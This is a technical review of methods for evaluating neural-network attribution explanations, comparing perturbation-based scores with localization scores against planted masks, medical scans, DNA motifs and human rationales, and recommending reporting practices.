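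Because the network's computation is known, a bad score can't be due to the network using an unexpected shortcut. This helped Lee and colleagues find a mistake in Captum, a popular software library for attributions. One test contains features that have no effect on the predicted class, yet Captum's version of the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9 on it. They traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the logits. Correcting it reduced the error to zero. With a trained network, they would have struggled to rule out that it really used those features.

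Their image experiments, which use trained networks, show how the ambiguity returns. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images. In one version the backgrounds were balanced across classes, and in the other they tended to match the class:

| Backgrounds | Test accuracy | Share of Integrated Gradients attribution on the shape |
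|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 86% | 0.95 |
| Matching the class | 93% | 0.53 |

The networks with the higher average accuracy seem to have relied less on the shape, though accuracy varied by more than ten percentage points between training runs. For vision transformers, only about 0.7 of the attribution fell on the shape, even when the backgrounds were balanced. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because transformers can draw on any part of the picture. The attributions could also be wrong, and the mask can't show which explanation is right.

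#### What known weights leave open

Even when you know every weight, you still have to decide what counts as the correct attribution. Lee and colleagues calculated most of their ground-truth attributions by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero. As with the function $x_1x_2$, a different baseline or a different way of sharing credit can give another valid answer. On their test of interacting features, Integrated Gradients had no error and a Shapley-value method had an error of 0.073. That gap might reflect a different rule for dividing credit between interacting features rather than an error about the network.

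If a hand-built network never reads a feature, any attribution that credits the feature is wrong about the model, regardless of this choice. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) found that attribution methods for graph networks often marked unimportant edges as important.

#### The cost in realism

Hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones. Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on both kinds and measured each attribution's mean squared error against the answer key:

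| Method and test | Hand-built | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, cancelling features | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley-value sampling, cancelling features | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients, logical AND | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Shapley-value sampling, logical AND | 0.010 | 0.045 |

For cancelling features, Shapley-value sampling was clearly better on the hand-built networks but slightly worse on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that their hand-built network forced the slopes to exactly zero, while trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons. The trained networks also made more prediction errors, which made their ground truth less reliable. A method's rank on hand-built networks is therefore weak evidence for its rank on a trained ResNet.

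Researchers have extended the approach to more specialised models, including molecular graph networks in *WOMBAT* (2026). XAI-Units covers tables, images and text, but not time series. Adding a hand-built classifier that uses a known part of each window would strengthen Baer and colleagues' experiments. If DS and AUC-PR still favoured opposite classes when the mask marked exactly the steps the classifier used, a wrong mask couldn't be the cause of the disagreement.

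## Does the disagreement appear outside synthetic time series?

Perturbation and localization scores also disagree on brain scans, although the evidence is weaker than for synthetic series. They agree on some other data. Comparing them on real data requires a record of which parts of the input support the label, so researchers use substitutes such as radiologists' outlines of tumours, known binding sites in DNA, or words that readers have marked. As with a planted mask, the network may use other parts of the input instead.

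### Brain scans

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumour in every slice. The team compared ordinary training with a version that also rewards consistency, meaning that the heatmap for a flipped or cropped scan should match the flipped or cropped heatmap of the original. They explained both networks with Grad-CAM and averaged the results over five splits of the patients:

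| Score | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF, short for "iterative removal of features", is a deletion test that removes whole regions of the picture instead of single pixels.

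Both localization scores improved, while the perturbation scores did not change in a consistent direction. The localization gains were at least twice the standard deviation across the five splits, but insertion and deletion each changed by less than one standard deviation. Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from such small differences. It is safer to conclude that localization improved without a clear change in the perturbation scores than that the two moved in opposite directions.

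The areas under the insertion and deletion curves also both grew by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. If both tests used the same blank image, that gap is the degradation score (DS) for a complete run. The second network may simply assign higher probabilities to damaged scans, which would improve insertion and worsen deletion whatever the heatmap looks like.

The experiment compares two networks as well as two sets of heatmaps. If consistency training changed which pixels the network relies on, both sets of heatmaps could be equally accurate, each for its own network. In Baer and colleagues' synthetic experiments, by contrast, both scores applied to the same attribution for the same network.

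The tumour outlines may not mark what either network used. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Either Grad-CAM missed the evidence the networks used or that evidence was outside the tumour, and we can't tell which from the outlines.

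### Where the two scores agree

*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest agreement. Its data are also synthetic but differ from Baer and colleagues' series in most other ways. Each series imitates a week of web traffic in 1,008 steps, with daily and weekly cycles. One class is normal traffic, and each of the other nine has its own kind of disturbance, such as spikes, added noise or a sudden cutoff.

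Early and colleagues modified standard networks to make a prediction at every time step and combine these into one prediction for the whole series, so the step-by-step predictions can serve as attributions. They tried four ways of combining them, which they call pooling, and compared the results with two existing methods, SHAP and class activation mapping (CAM), which reads a heatmap from the network's last layers.

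Their perturbation score, AOPCR, is the average drop along a MoRF (most relevant first) curve minus the drop for random orders. They altered 5% of the series at a time and stopped at half. Their localization score, NDCG@n, checks the top $n$ steps of the ranking, where $n$ is the number of disturbed steps. A disturbed step at rank $j$ earns $1/\log_2(j+1)$, so early hits count more, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For InceptionTime, the results were:

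| Attribution | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|
| Instance pooling | 13.19 | 0.704 |
| CAM | 12.47 | 0.707 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 11.10 | 0.694 |
| Additive pooling | 10.27 | 0.684 |
| Attention pooling | −1.60 | 0.420 |
| SHAP, best version | −4.02 | 0.259 |

The two orders are the same except that the top two methods are swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.94. With the other two network types, one of the pooling methods came first on both scores and SHAP came last on both.

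Early and colleagues attribute the swap to sparse explanations. For series with a cutoff, their network mainly marked the start and end of the disturbed stretch. This improves the AOPCR score, because altering fewer steps is enough to undo the prediction, but it lowers the NDCG@n score, which also depends on marking the steps in the middle. Baer and colleagues suggest something similar about the edges of a raised level.

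Several things make agreement easier here. SHAP had only 500 samples to estimate the effects of 1,008 steps, and attention pooling doesn't produce a separate explanation for each class, so these two methods were weak and easy to tell apart from the other four, whose NDCG@n values differ by just 0.023. The table also averages over hundreds of series, which removes most of the noise in individual scores, whereas Baer and colleagues calculated a correlation for each series. AOPCR values above 1 can't be drops in probability, so the test probably used raw class scores, which don't flatten out as probabilities do when the model is confident.

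The two scores no longer agree when you compare networks instead of methods. The best AOPCR was 24.9 for ResNet and 13.2 for InceptionTime, but the best NDCG@n, the localization score, was 0.59 for ResNet and 0.71 for InceptionTime. Which network seems easier to explain therefore depends on the score used, although the AOPCR comparison may mean little because raw class scores have no common scale across networks.

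#### DNA sequences

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, applied both kinds of score to real biological data. Their networks predict whether a protein called a transcription factor will attach to a stretch of DNA. These proteins usually attach at a short pattern called a motif. The study tested five transcription factors, three networks and five attribution methods, and took the motif locations from a database of experimentally supported binding sites. To score localization, they found the motif-length stretch with the highest total attribution and measured how much of it overlapped the real motif. They used deletion and insertion as the perturbation scores.

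On one of the networks, the same tasks scored poorly on both overlap and deletion area. For CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method, and masking the top-ranked letters lowered the prediction. For SP1 and TBP, most overlaps were close to zero and the deletion areas were close to 1, the worst possible value.

An attribution can be correct even if both scores are poor. Zhou and colleagues chose SP1 and TBP because their binding sites lie in DNA with an unusual mix of letters, which a network could use as a shortcut. If it did, the evidence would be spread over the whole sequence. Both scores would then be poor, because masking a few letters would hardly affect the prediction and a correct attribution would fall mostly outside the motif. The comparison is also between tasks rather than methods. Both scores can be lower on some tasks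 than on others even if they rank the methods differently within each task.

### Words that people marked

For text, the usual substitute for a mask is a human rationale, the words a reader selected to justify a label. The ERASER benchmark, which introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also scores attributions by their overlap with these rationales.

This overlap measures plausibility. A reader might mark "a dull plot and wooden acting" as the reason a film review is negative, while the network uses only "dull". An attribution that marks only that word would score well on comprehensiveness and badly on recall. A mismatch in text is therefore expected, and it supports the time-series result less than a mismatch against a planted feature does, because an accurate network is more likely to use the planted feature.

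### Earlier contradictions in images

Researchers had noticed conflicts between masks and other tests before anyone compared classes. Arras and colleagues found that some of their rankings in the CLEVR-XAI experiments contradicted earlier studies, which had used tests other than pixel flipping. One study used randomization tests, which scramble a network's weights or its training labels and check whether the heatmaps change. The other used ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test.

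The sharpest conflict was over Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests and Guided Backpropagation had failed them, but on the CLEVR-XAI masks, Guided Backpropagation had a mean relevance mass accuracy of 0.58 and Grad-CAM only 0.09.

Guided Backpropagation put 0.72 of its attribution on objects of any kind and 0.58 on the object the question asked about. About four-fifths of the attribution on objects was therefore on the right one, in scenes with at least three objects. That would be hard to achieve without using the question, so the method is probably not just tracing the outlines of objects, which would overlap with a mask even if the heatmap had nothing to do with the network.

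Grad-CAM's low score partly reflects its coarse heatmaps, which can highlight roughly the right place and still miss a small mask. Its relevance rank accuracy was 0.17 overall but 0.55 when the target object covered more than 1,000 pixels.

In the earlier ROAR tests, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings, whereas both scored well against the masks. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference to the older tests changing the network or the data, though the studies also used different networks and pictures. The results show that conclusions about a method may not carry over from one test to another, but they don't show how two scores would compare on the same heatmap.

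### Perturbation scores disagree with each other

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) asked whether perturbation scores are consistent with one another. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used four attribution methods to explain its predictions on 10,000 test images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

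They recorded the average drop in probability for MoRF and for LeRF (least relevant first), altering up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also computed a third score, called faithfulness, by altering one pixel at a time and correlating the drops with the attributions. Across pictures, the scores had these rank correlations:

| Pair of scores | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and MoRF drop | 0.00 | 0.34 |
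| Faithfulness and LeRF drop | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF drop and LeRF drop | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| MoRF drop with average colour and with random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The correlation of 0.77 in the third row means that pictures with a good MoRF score usually had a bad LeRF score, since a large drop is good for MoRF but bad for LeRF. This is probably because some predictions are fragile and fall wherever you alter the picture. DS, which compares the two drops, should be less affected.

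The two orders also produced opposite rankings of the attribution methods, and the edge detector was among the best on LeRF. The detector gives low ranks to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. A method can therefore score well on LeRF without using any information about the network.

Tomsett and colleagues then measured whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from picture to picture, using Krippendorff's alpha:

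$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, so the best method on average did not reliably predict the best method for the next picture.

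The two methods with signed attributions did worse than random on LeRF, partly because the network gave 59% of the pictures a probability above 0.99. They did better than random on the 1,600 pictures with a probability of 0.8 or less. On CLEVR-XAI, localization was better when the network was more confident, and the mean relevance mass accuracy of layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on the most confident answers. Confidence may therefore increase the disagreement between perturbation scores and ground-truth scores, although these results come from different networks.

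#### How much this limits other correlations

If perturbation scores barely agree with one another, they can't all agree closely with localization. Suppose two perturbation scores have a correlation of $r$, and each has the same correlation with a localization score. That shared correlation can be no higher than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

The limit is 0.71 when $r$ is 0 and 0.82 when $r$ is 0.34. This is fairly loose, and one of the two scores could still match localization almost perfectly if the other didn't. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't explain why Baer and colleagues found average correlations below 0.3, but they do mean that a correlation found with one perturbation score may not hold for another.

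#### Newer comparisons

Later work is mixed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion don't usually agree. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that can beat leading methods on existing scores. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that comparisons between classes depend on whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the true one. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how networks are trained, which attributes the low alpha values partly to the network.

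The best counterexample is *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 attribution methods on four models that read documents, using eight datasets and 17 scores. It found moderate to strong agreement among several scores for faithfulness and for how concentrated an explanation is, but judged two other scores unreliable. It may have helped that the study altered whole words and patches of the page instead of single pixels, and compared candidate replacement values by how well each model performed when random parts of the document were replaced. Low agreement is therefore not inevitable, and the results from one small image network shouldn't be generalized to all perturbation tests.

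Localization scores can disagree too. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks. CAM-based methods did best on most of the networks when a hit meant landing inside a box drawn around the object. Scoring against pixel-accurate masks showed that they led largely because the box score was saturated, with too little room at the top to separate precise heatmaps from rough ones. A faithfulness correlation, which is a perturbation score, hardly distinguished the methods. When one score barely separates the methods and another is saturated, a low correlation between the two is weak evidence that they measure different things.

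### Has anyone reproduced the class reversal?

Baer and colleagues' most distinctive result was that the class with the better localization often had the worse DS. The brain scans contain something similar, although Akter and colleagues don't discuss it. With ordinary training, the scores for each tumour type were:

| Tumour type | Pointing game | Deletion (lower is better) | IROF (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
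|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | above 27% | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Glioma | 25% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Pituitary | 7% | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Meningioma must have localized best, since the other two types are below the overall average of 27%. Insertion ranks the three types in the same order as localization, but deletion reverses that order. The difference between insertion and deletion, the closest equivalent of DS, puts meningioma last but still has glioma ahead of pituitary. Whether the ranking reverses therefore depends on the perturbation score.

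The most likely explanation is the one Baer and colleagues proposed for time series. For pituitary tumours, the areas under the deletion and insertion curves are both small, so the network rarely predicts "pituitary" when much of the scan is missing. For meningioma, both areas are large, as expected if damaging a scan shifts the network's prediction towards meningioma. Because a small area is good on deletion and bad on insertion, the same shift improves one score and worsens the other. Running the network once on a fully blanked scan would test this, because every complete deletion run ends with that scan.

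Part of the localization gap could also come from tumour size. Neither localization score corrects for prevalence, so even random heatmaps would score lower on a tumour type that covers fewer pixels.

Tomsett and colleagues saw a similar shift in images in 2019. Pictures of frogs had better MoRF scores than other classes but worse LeRF scores, which means that the network's "frog" predictions fell easily whichever pixels changed. Tomsett and colleagues left the cause for future work. Their result shows that perturbation scores depend on the class in images as well as in time series, but without ground-truth masks it can't show a reversal relative to localization scores.

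The class dependence of perturbation scores has reappeared in images, but the reversal has only partial support, from one dataset, one attribution method and one type of network. A stronger test could use the mosaics from *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024). Each mosaic is a grid of four photographs, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and attribution on the other two counts as an error. One set of mosaics pairs two similar breeds of mountain dog. The correct area is always half the picture, so prevalence is the same for both breeds, and the network doesn't need retraining. Calculating DS and precision-recall separately for each breed would show whether the reversal occurs in real photographs.

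## Which score should be used for which claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single score suits every purpose, because an attribution can be interpreted as different claims about the model. The same heatmap could mean that the prediction would fall without the highlighted steps, that those steps are enough to support the prediction, or that changing each step would change the output by a stated amount. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so choosing a score requires first deciding which claim the attribution is meant to support.

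### What a score consists of

Shanklin and colleagues break a score down into three choices. The degradation score (DS) makes them like this:

| Choice | In DS |
|---|---|
| Which altered inputs to compare with the original | The series along the MoRF and LeRF runs |
| What counts as a good response from the model | A low probability during MoRF, a high one during LeRF |
| How to combine the responses | An average |

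They rewrite eight published scores in this form and group them by what they measure. Some measure how well the attribution's values predict the size of the change in output. Others measure whether the output changes when you perturb the top-ranked features, and a third group measures whether it stays the same when you keep only those features. DS combines the last two kinds of measurement.

AUC-PR doesn't fit this form because it uses only the ranking and the mask, while Shanklin and colleagues require the assessment to depend on the model's output. By their definition, AUC-PR isn't a measure of faithfulness.

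Changing one of the choices can change the conclusion. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted simple models to imitate a neural network around a chosen input. A perfect imitation scored 1, and one no better than a constant guess scored 0. The average score was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the chosen input, which is the region an explanation of that input describes.

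#### When two scores prefer opposite explanations

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores "rank-non-equivalent" if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations that the scores put in opposite orders. Their example compares sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, the average squared gap between the output change that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. The model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they select the two top-ranked features:

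| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution ranks first on each score. The one in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but it ranks last on the other two scores because the features interact and the two it ranks highest are not the most important pair.

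### Different targets or noisy measurements?

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) instead treats scores of the same kind as estimators of one underlying quality that nobody can observe directly. Baer and colleagues took the same view of perturbation and localization scores in March 2026. If this view is right, the scores disagree because of measurement error, and the remedy is better measurement.

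Measurement error can't explain every disagreement. In the four-feature example, the three scores conflict even though we know every output and sample nothing. But the example shows only that such conflicts are possible, not how much of the disagreement in real experiments comes from error.

Repeating the measurements would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose you compute DS twice for the same attributions, using different random noise as the replacement, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of $R_1$. Let $R_2$ be the same figure for the other score. Random error weakens the correlation between the scores, and a standard correction estimates what it would be without that error:

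$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

AUC-PR involves no random draws once the attribution is computed, so its $R$ is 1. If $R$ for DS were 0.5, the correction would raise the highest average correlation in Baer and colleagues' synthetic experiments only from 0.29 to about 0.41. Most of the disagreement would then come from something other than random draws. A correction that brought the correlation close to 1 would support the view that both scores measure the same thing.

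Repeating a test can't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as a replacement value that always favours class 0, but changing the replacement value can. Whether a conflict between two replacement values counts as an error depends on the claim. If an engineer wants to know what happens when a sensor fails and reads zero, then zero is part of the question. If the claim is only that the network uses a certain stretch of the series, zero and noise are two ways of testing it, and a conflict means that at least one test is misleading. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether the replacement value is part of the question or only part of the test.

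A difference in targets explains the disagreement between DS and AUC-PR more convincingly than measurement error does. Measuring overlap with a mask more precisely won't show how the model responds. Measurement error is a better explanation when two perturbation scores test the same claim and differ only in their replacement values.

### Matching the test to the claim

#### A developer hunting a shortcut

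Suppose a developer suspects that a network recognises faulty engines by a hum from the test bench where most of them were recorded. The claim is about this network, so the developer has to test it by changing the network's inputs. The developer can use an attribution to help decide where to look, then remove the whole hum, or move it from faulty recordings to healthy ones, and see whether the logits change.

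An attribution can get a high DS by correctly marking the hum, so a high DS doesn't mean that the network is free of shortcuts. Burger makes the same point about simple models that imitate a complex one, since a faithful imitation can reproduce the original's spurious relationships.

A high AUC-PR against the engine's real fault signal doesn't show that the network uses that signal, because an attribution method can mark it even when the network relies on something else. In the MRI study, localization improved without a clear change in the perturbation scores. A localization score is more useful if the mask covers the suspected shortcut, but the developer still has to confirm that changing the shortcut changes the prediction.

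If removing the hum has no effect, the network might still use it as a backup. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also notes this risk. So the developer should also remove the fault signal and check whether the hum alone can produce the prediction.

#### A scientist looking for the signal in the data

A cardiologist might want to know which part of a heartbeat differs between patients and healthy people. The answer is a claim about hearts, and one network's behaviour is only indirect evidence for it. The network may not use a part of the heartbeat that is useful but redundant, or it may rely on a suppressor that doesn't differ between the groups.

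AUC-PR on planted data is relevant to this claim because it measures how well an attribution method recovers a known class difference. Recall matters more to the cardiologist than to the developer, who may need to find only one shortcut. But a high score on planted data doesn't show that the method found the right part of a real heartbeat, since the real difference may be nothing like the planted one. The cardiologist can test the part the method found directly, by training new models with and without it and comparing their accuracy on new patients.

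*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) offers a way to test both kinds of claim on tabular data. It turns an explanation into a predictor by reading off each feature's effect and adding the effects up. Comparing the predictions with the model's outputs tests how well the explanation describes the model, while comparing them with the real outcomes shows how much of the task the explanation captures.

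On 13 real datasets, the original models predicted the real outcomes with an average ROC area of 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the predictor built from SHAP and 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. A scientist interested only in the separate effect of each feature might do as well with an additive model and no attributions. These datasets are tables, where each column has a fixed meaning, so the results may not carry over to time series.

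#### An auditor checking a credit refusal

Under the official interpretation of the American credit rules, the reasons on a refusal notice must describe the "factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. An auditor therefore has to test the lender's own model on the applicant's own file.

Researchers at Wells Fargo made the bank proposal that Shanklin and colleagues examine. It compares the applicant with an approved profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons stated in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the approved profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' example instead uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every measure.

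Interactions between factors are harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Working out three possible notices gives:

| Two reasons on the notice | Sum of Shapley shares | Fall if the applicant fixes both | Amount left if only these are adverse |
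|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, high credit use | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bank's method would choose the top row, as would sufficiency, which corresponds to the last column. Comprehensiveness, which corresponds to the second-to-last column, favours the middle row, whose factor would lower the log-odds by 4 if the applicant fixed it alone. Comprehensiveness is therefore better for helping people improve their applications or spot errors in their records. Shanklin and colleagues don't treat this as a general rule, because if a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, fixing only one won't remove it.

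A good value on either score wouldn't show that the reasons are lawful, or that fixing them would get the loan approved. The auditor also has to test the factors the notice leaves out. AXE is unsuitable for this because it can credit a factor the model doesn't use.

Random noise is a poor replacement for financial data. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features from census records, and about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain can't be negative. Preserving the correlations between features made almost no difference. Using values from real approved applicants would avoid many of these impossible records.

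### A procedure for comparing attribution methods

Researchers should start by writing down the claim, the score and all its settings before seeing any results. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* counts at least three free settings in most faithfulness scores but one or none in localization scores, so it is easier to choose settings that make a favoured method win on a faithfulness score. Fixing the settings in advance prevents this, and stating the claim lets readers check whether the score is relevant to it.

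Scores are best reported separately for each class, because neither an overall average nor DS_c shows which class has the low score. If there is a gap between classes, repeating the calculation on logits is a way to check for saturation.

The next step is to vary the replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on photographs and found that their ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that this happens even with a linear model, where Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion are among the best possible methods if the test sets features to zero, but Gradients and SmoothGrad are the best if it adds uniform noise.

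Which feature appears more important can depend on how you perturb the input. Suppose a linear model has a feature A with a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and a feature B with a weight of 1 and a value of 4. Setting A to zero changes the output by 3 and setting B to zero changes it by 4, so B ranks higher. Adding noise with an average size of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher. If the ranking of your attribution methods reverses when you change the perturbation, you can't conclude from it that one method describes the model better in general.

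A stable order doesn't prove that a test is good. Picard and colleagues found that insertion scores were much more stable than deletion scores, but 80% of the insertion score came from inputs far from anything the network had been trained on. They suggest checking what the network predicts for an input that consists entirely of the replacement. The prediction shouldn't favor any class, but for most of the replacements they tested, the network confidently predicted one. This check takes one extra run per replacement and can reveal a bias before you score anything.

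Random rankings show how high a score can be by chance. If the real attributions don't beat them, either the attributions are poor or the test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones. A ranking that doesn't use the model, such as sorting measurements by their absolute size, is also a useful control. Selbæk and Hammer included a similar control, a predictor that used no explanation and simply averaged the model's outputs at each value of a feature. It reproduced 78% of the variation in the model's outputs, compared with 81% to 82% for the three explanation methods in that comparison, so the explanations added only about 3 to 4 percentage points.

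#### Damaging an explanation on purpose

You can test the score itself by taking a reasonable attribution, replacing a growing share of it with noise, and checking that the score gets steadily worse. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, did this with six levels of noise. They compared four scores:

- Fidelity measures how much accuracy falls when you remove the top-ranked features, or when you keep only those.
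- ROAR retrains the network on the altered inputs.
- R-Fidelity removes a random part of the top-ranked or low-ranked features, so the input changes less.
- F-Fidelity does the same, but first fine-tunes the network on inputs with random parts missing. The test then never removes more than the network saw missing during fine-tuning.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score's order and the true order, with signs set so that 1 means perfect agreement. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs, with attributions from Grad-CAM. Boiler contains 36-step sensor recordings for detecting mechanical faults, with attributions from Integrated Gradients.

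| Score | CIFAR-100, top features removed | Boiler, top features removed | Boiler, top features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | −0.81 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| R-Fidelity | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

On the photographs, Fidelity and ROAR generally ranked noisier heatmaps above cleaner ones. The Grad-CAM heatmaps still held some useful information, because all four scores recovered the correct order when the test kept the top-ranked features instead of removing them. On Boiler, the problem arose when the test kept features, which is the LeRF half of a test like DS. On another set of sensor recordings, all four scores gave the correct order overall, so a score that works on one dataset can fail on another.

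F-Fidelity did best in these tests, but its fine-tuning produces a somewhat different network from the one you wanted to explain. ROAR has the same problem in a more severe form. The problem matters most to the developer and the auditor, because their claims concern one particular model.

Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations too, and found that two other measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged versions better scores. Both measure how concentrated an attribution is, without using the model. Infidelity also failed their test when they shuffled an explanation's values.

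Hedström and colleagues test scores by changing the input or the network instead of the attribution. Their framework, MetaQuantus, first makes changes too small to alter the prediction. A good score should then stay about the same and rank the attribution methods in the same order. The framework also makes changes large enough to alter the prediction, which should make a good score worse. It combines the results into a number from 0 to 1. On ImageNet photographs, this number ranged across the ten scores tested from 0.480 for faithfulness correlation to 0.698 for pixel flipping, the original MoRF test.

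The pointing game got only 0.537. Its score fell in fewer than 3% of cases when Hedström and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. They suggest this is because the masks are large, so even a bad heatmap can have its highest point inside the object. A score that is already zero also can't fall.

These tests can detect a score that is unstable or doesn't respond to damage, but they can't show that it measures the right thing. DS and AUC-PR could both decline steadily as you add noise and still rank different attribution methods highest. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable score isn't necessarily a valid one.

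#### Planted data and disagreements

To connect a perturbation score with localization, researchers can run the whole pipeline on planted data that resemble the real data. For example, they can take real recordings from a single class, add a known pattern to half of them, and train the same kind of network to tell the halves apart. They can confirm that the network uses the pattern by checking that removing all of it changes the predictions. Then they can compute the perturbation and localization scores for every attribution method.

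A test with a planted pattern can reveal a bad baseline, or an attribution method that misses certain kinds of pattern. It also shows whether DS is highest for the methods that locate the pattern best. If it isn't, a high DS on the real recordings is weak evidence that an attribution found the right place. If it is, the evidence is stronger, but only for patterns like the planted one, so it helps to vary the planted pattern's shape and length.

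Finally, studies should report where scores disagree instead of only averaging them. For ResNet's class 0 results on Amplitude-Sine, with zeros as the replacement value, averaging DS and AUC-PR gives Integrated Gradients 0.47, Feature Occlusion 0.43 and Gradients 0.37. Integrated Gradients has the highest average although it located the sine wave least well, because the methods differed more on DS than on AUC-PR. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several kinds of score and reporting where they conflict. Burger also keeps separate results for how well an explanation matches the model, how realistic the altered inputs are and how much the explanation depends on sampling. With separate results, a developer and a scientist can each use the score that is relevant to their claim.

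### Do differences in scores matter to people?

Two methods can have different scores without anyone who uses their heatmaps noticing a difference. Baer and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw time series of 200 steps with a heatmap on top and predicted which of two classes an AI would choose. The class depended on whether a 30-step stretch contained a peak or a valley, which was hard to see without the heatmap because the rest of the series had similar bumps. Participants practised on 20 series with feedback and were then tested on 20 without it.

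The researchers divided the participants into four groups and moved the highlighted area sideways by a different amount for each group. Correctness meant the share of the highlighted area that still overlapped the true stretch:

| Correctness | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
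| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while many others scored close to chance. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Even a perfect heatmap didn't help everyone, because people still had to work out what to look for in the marked area.

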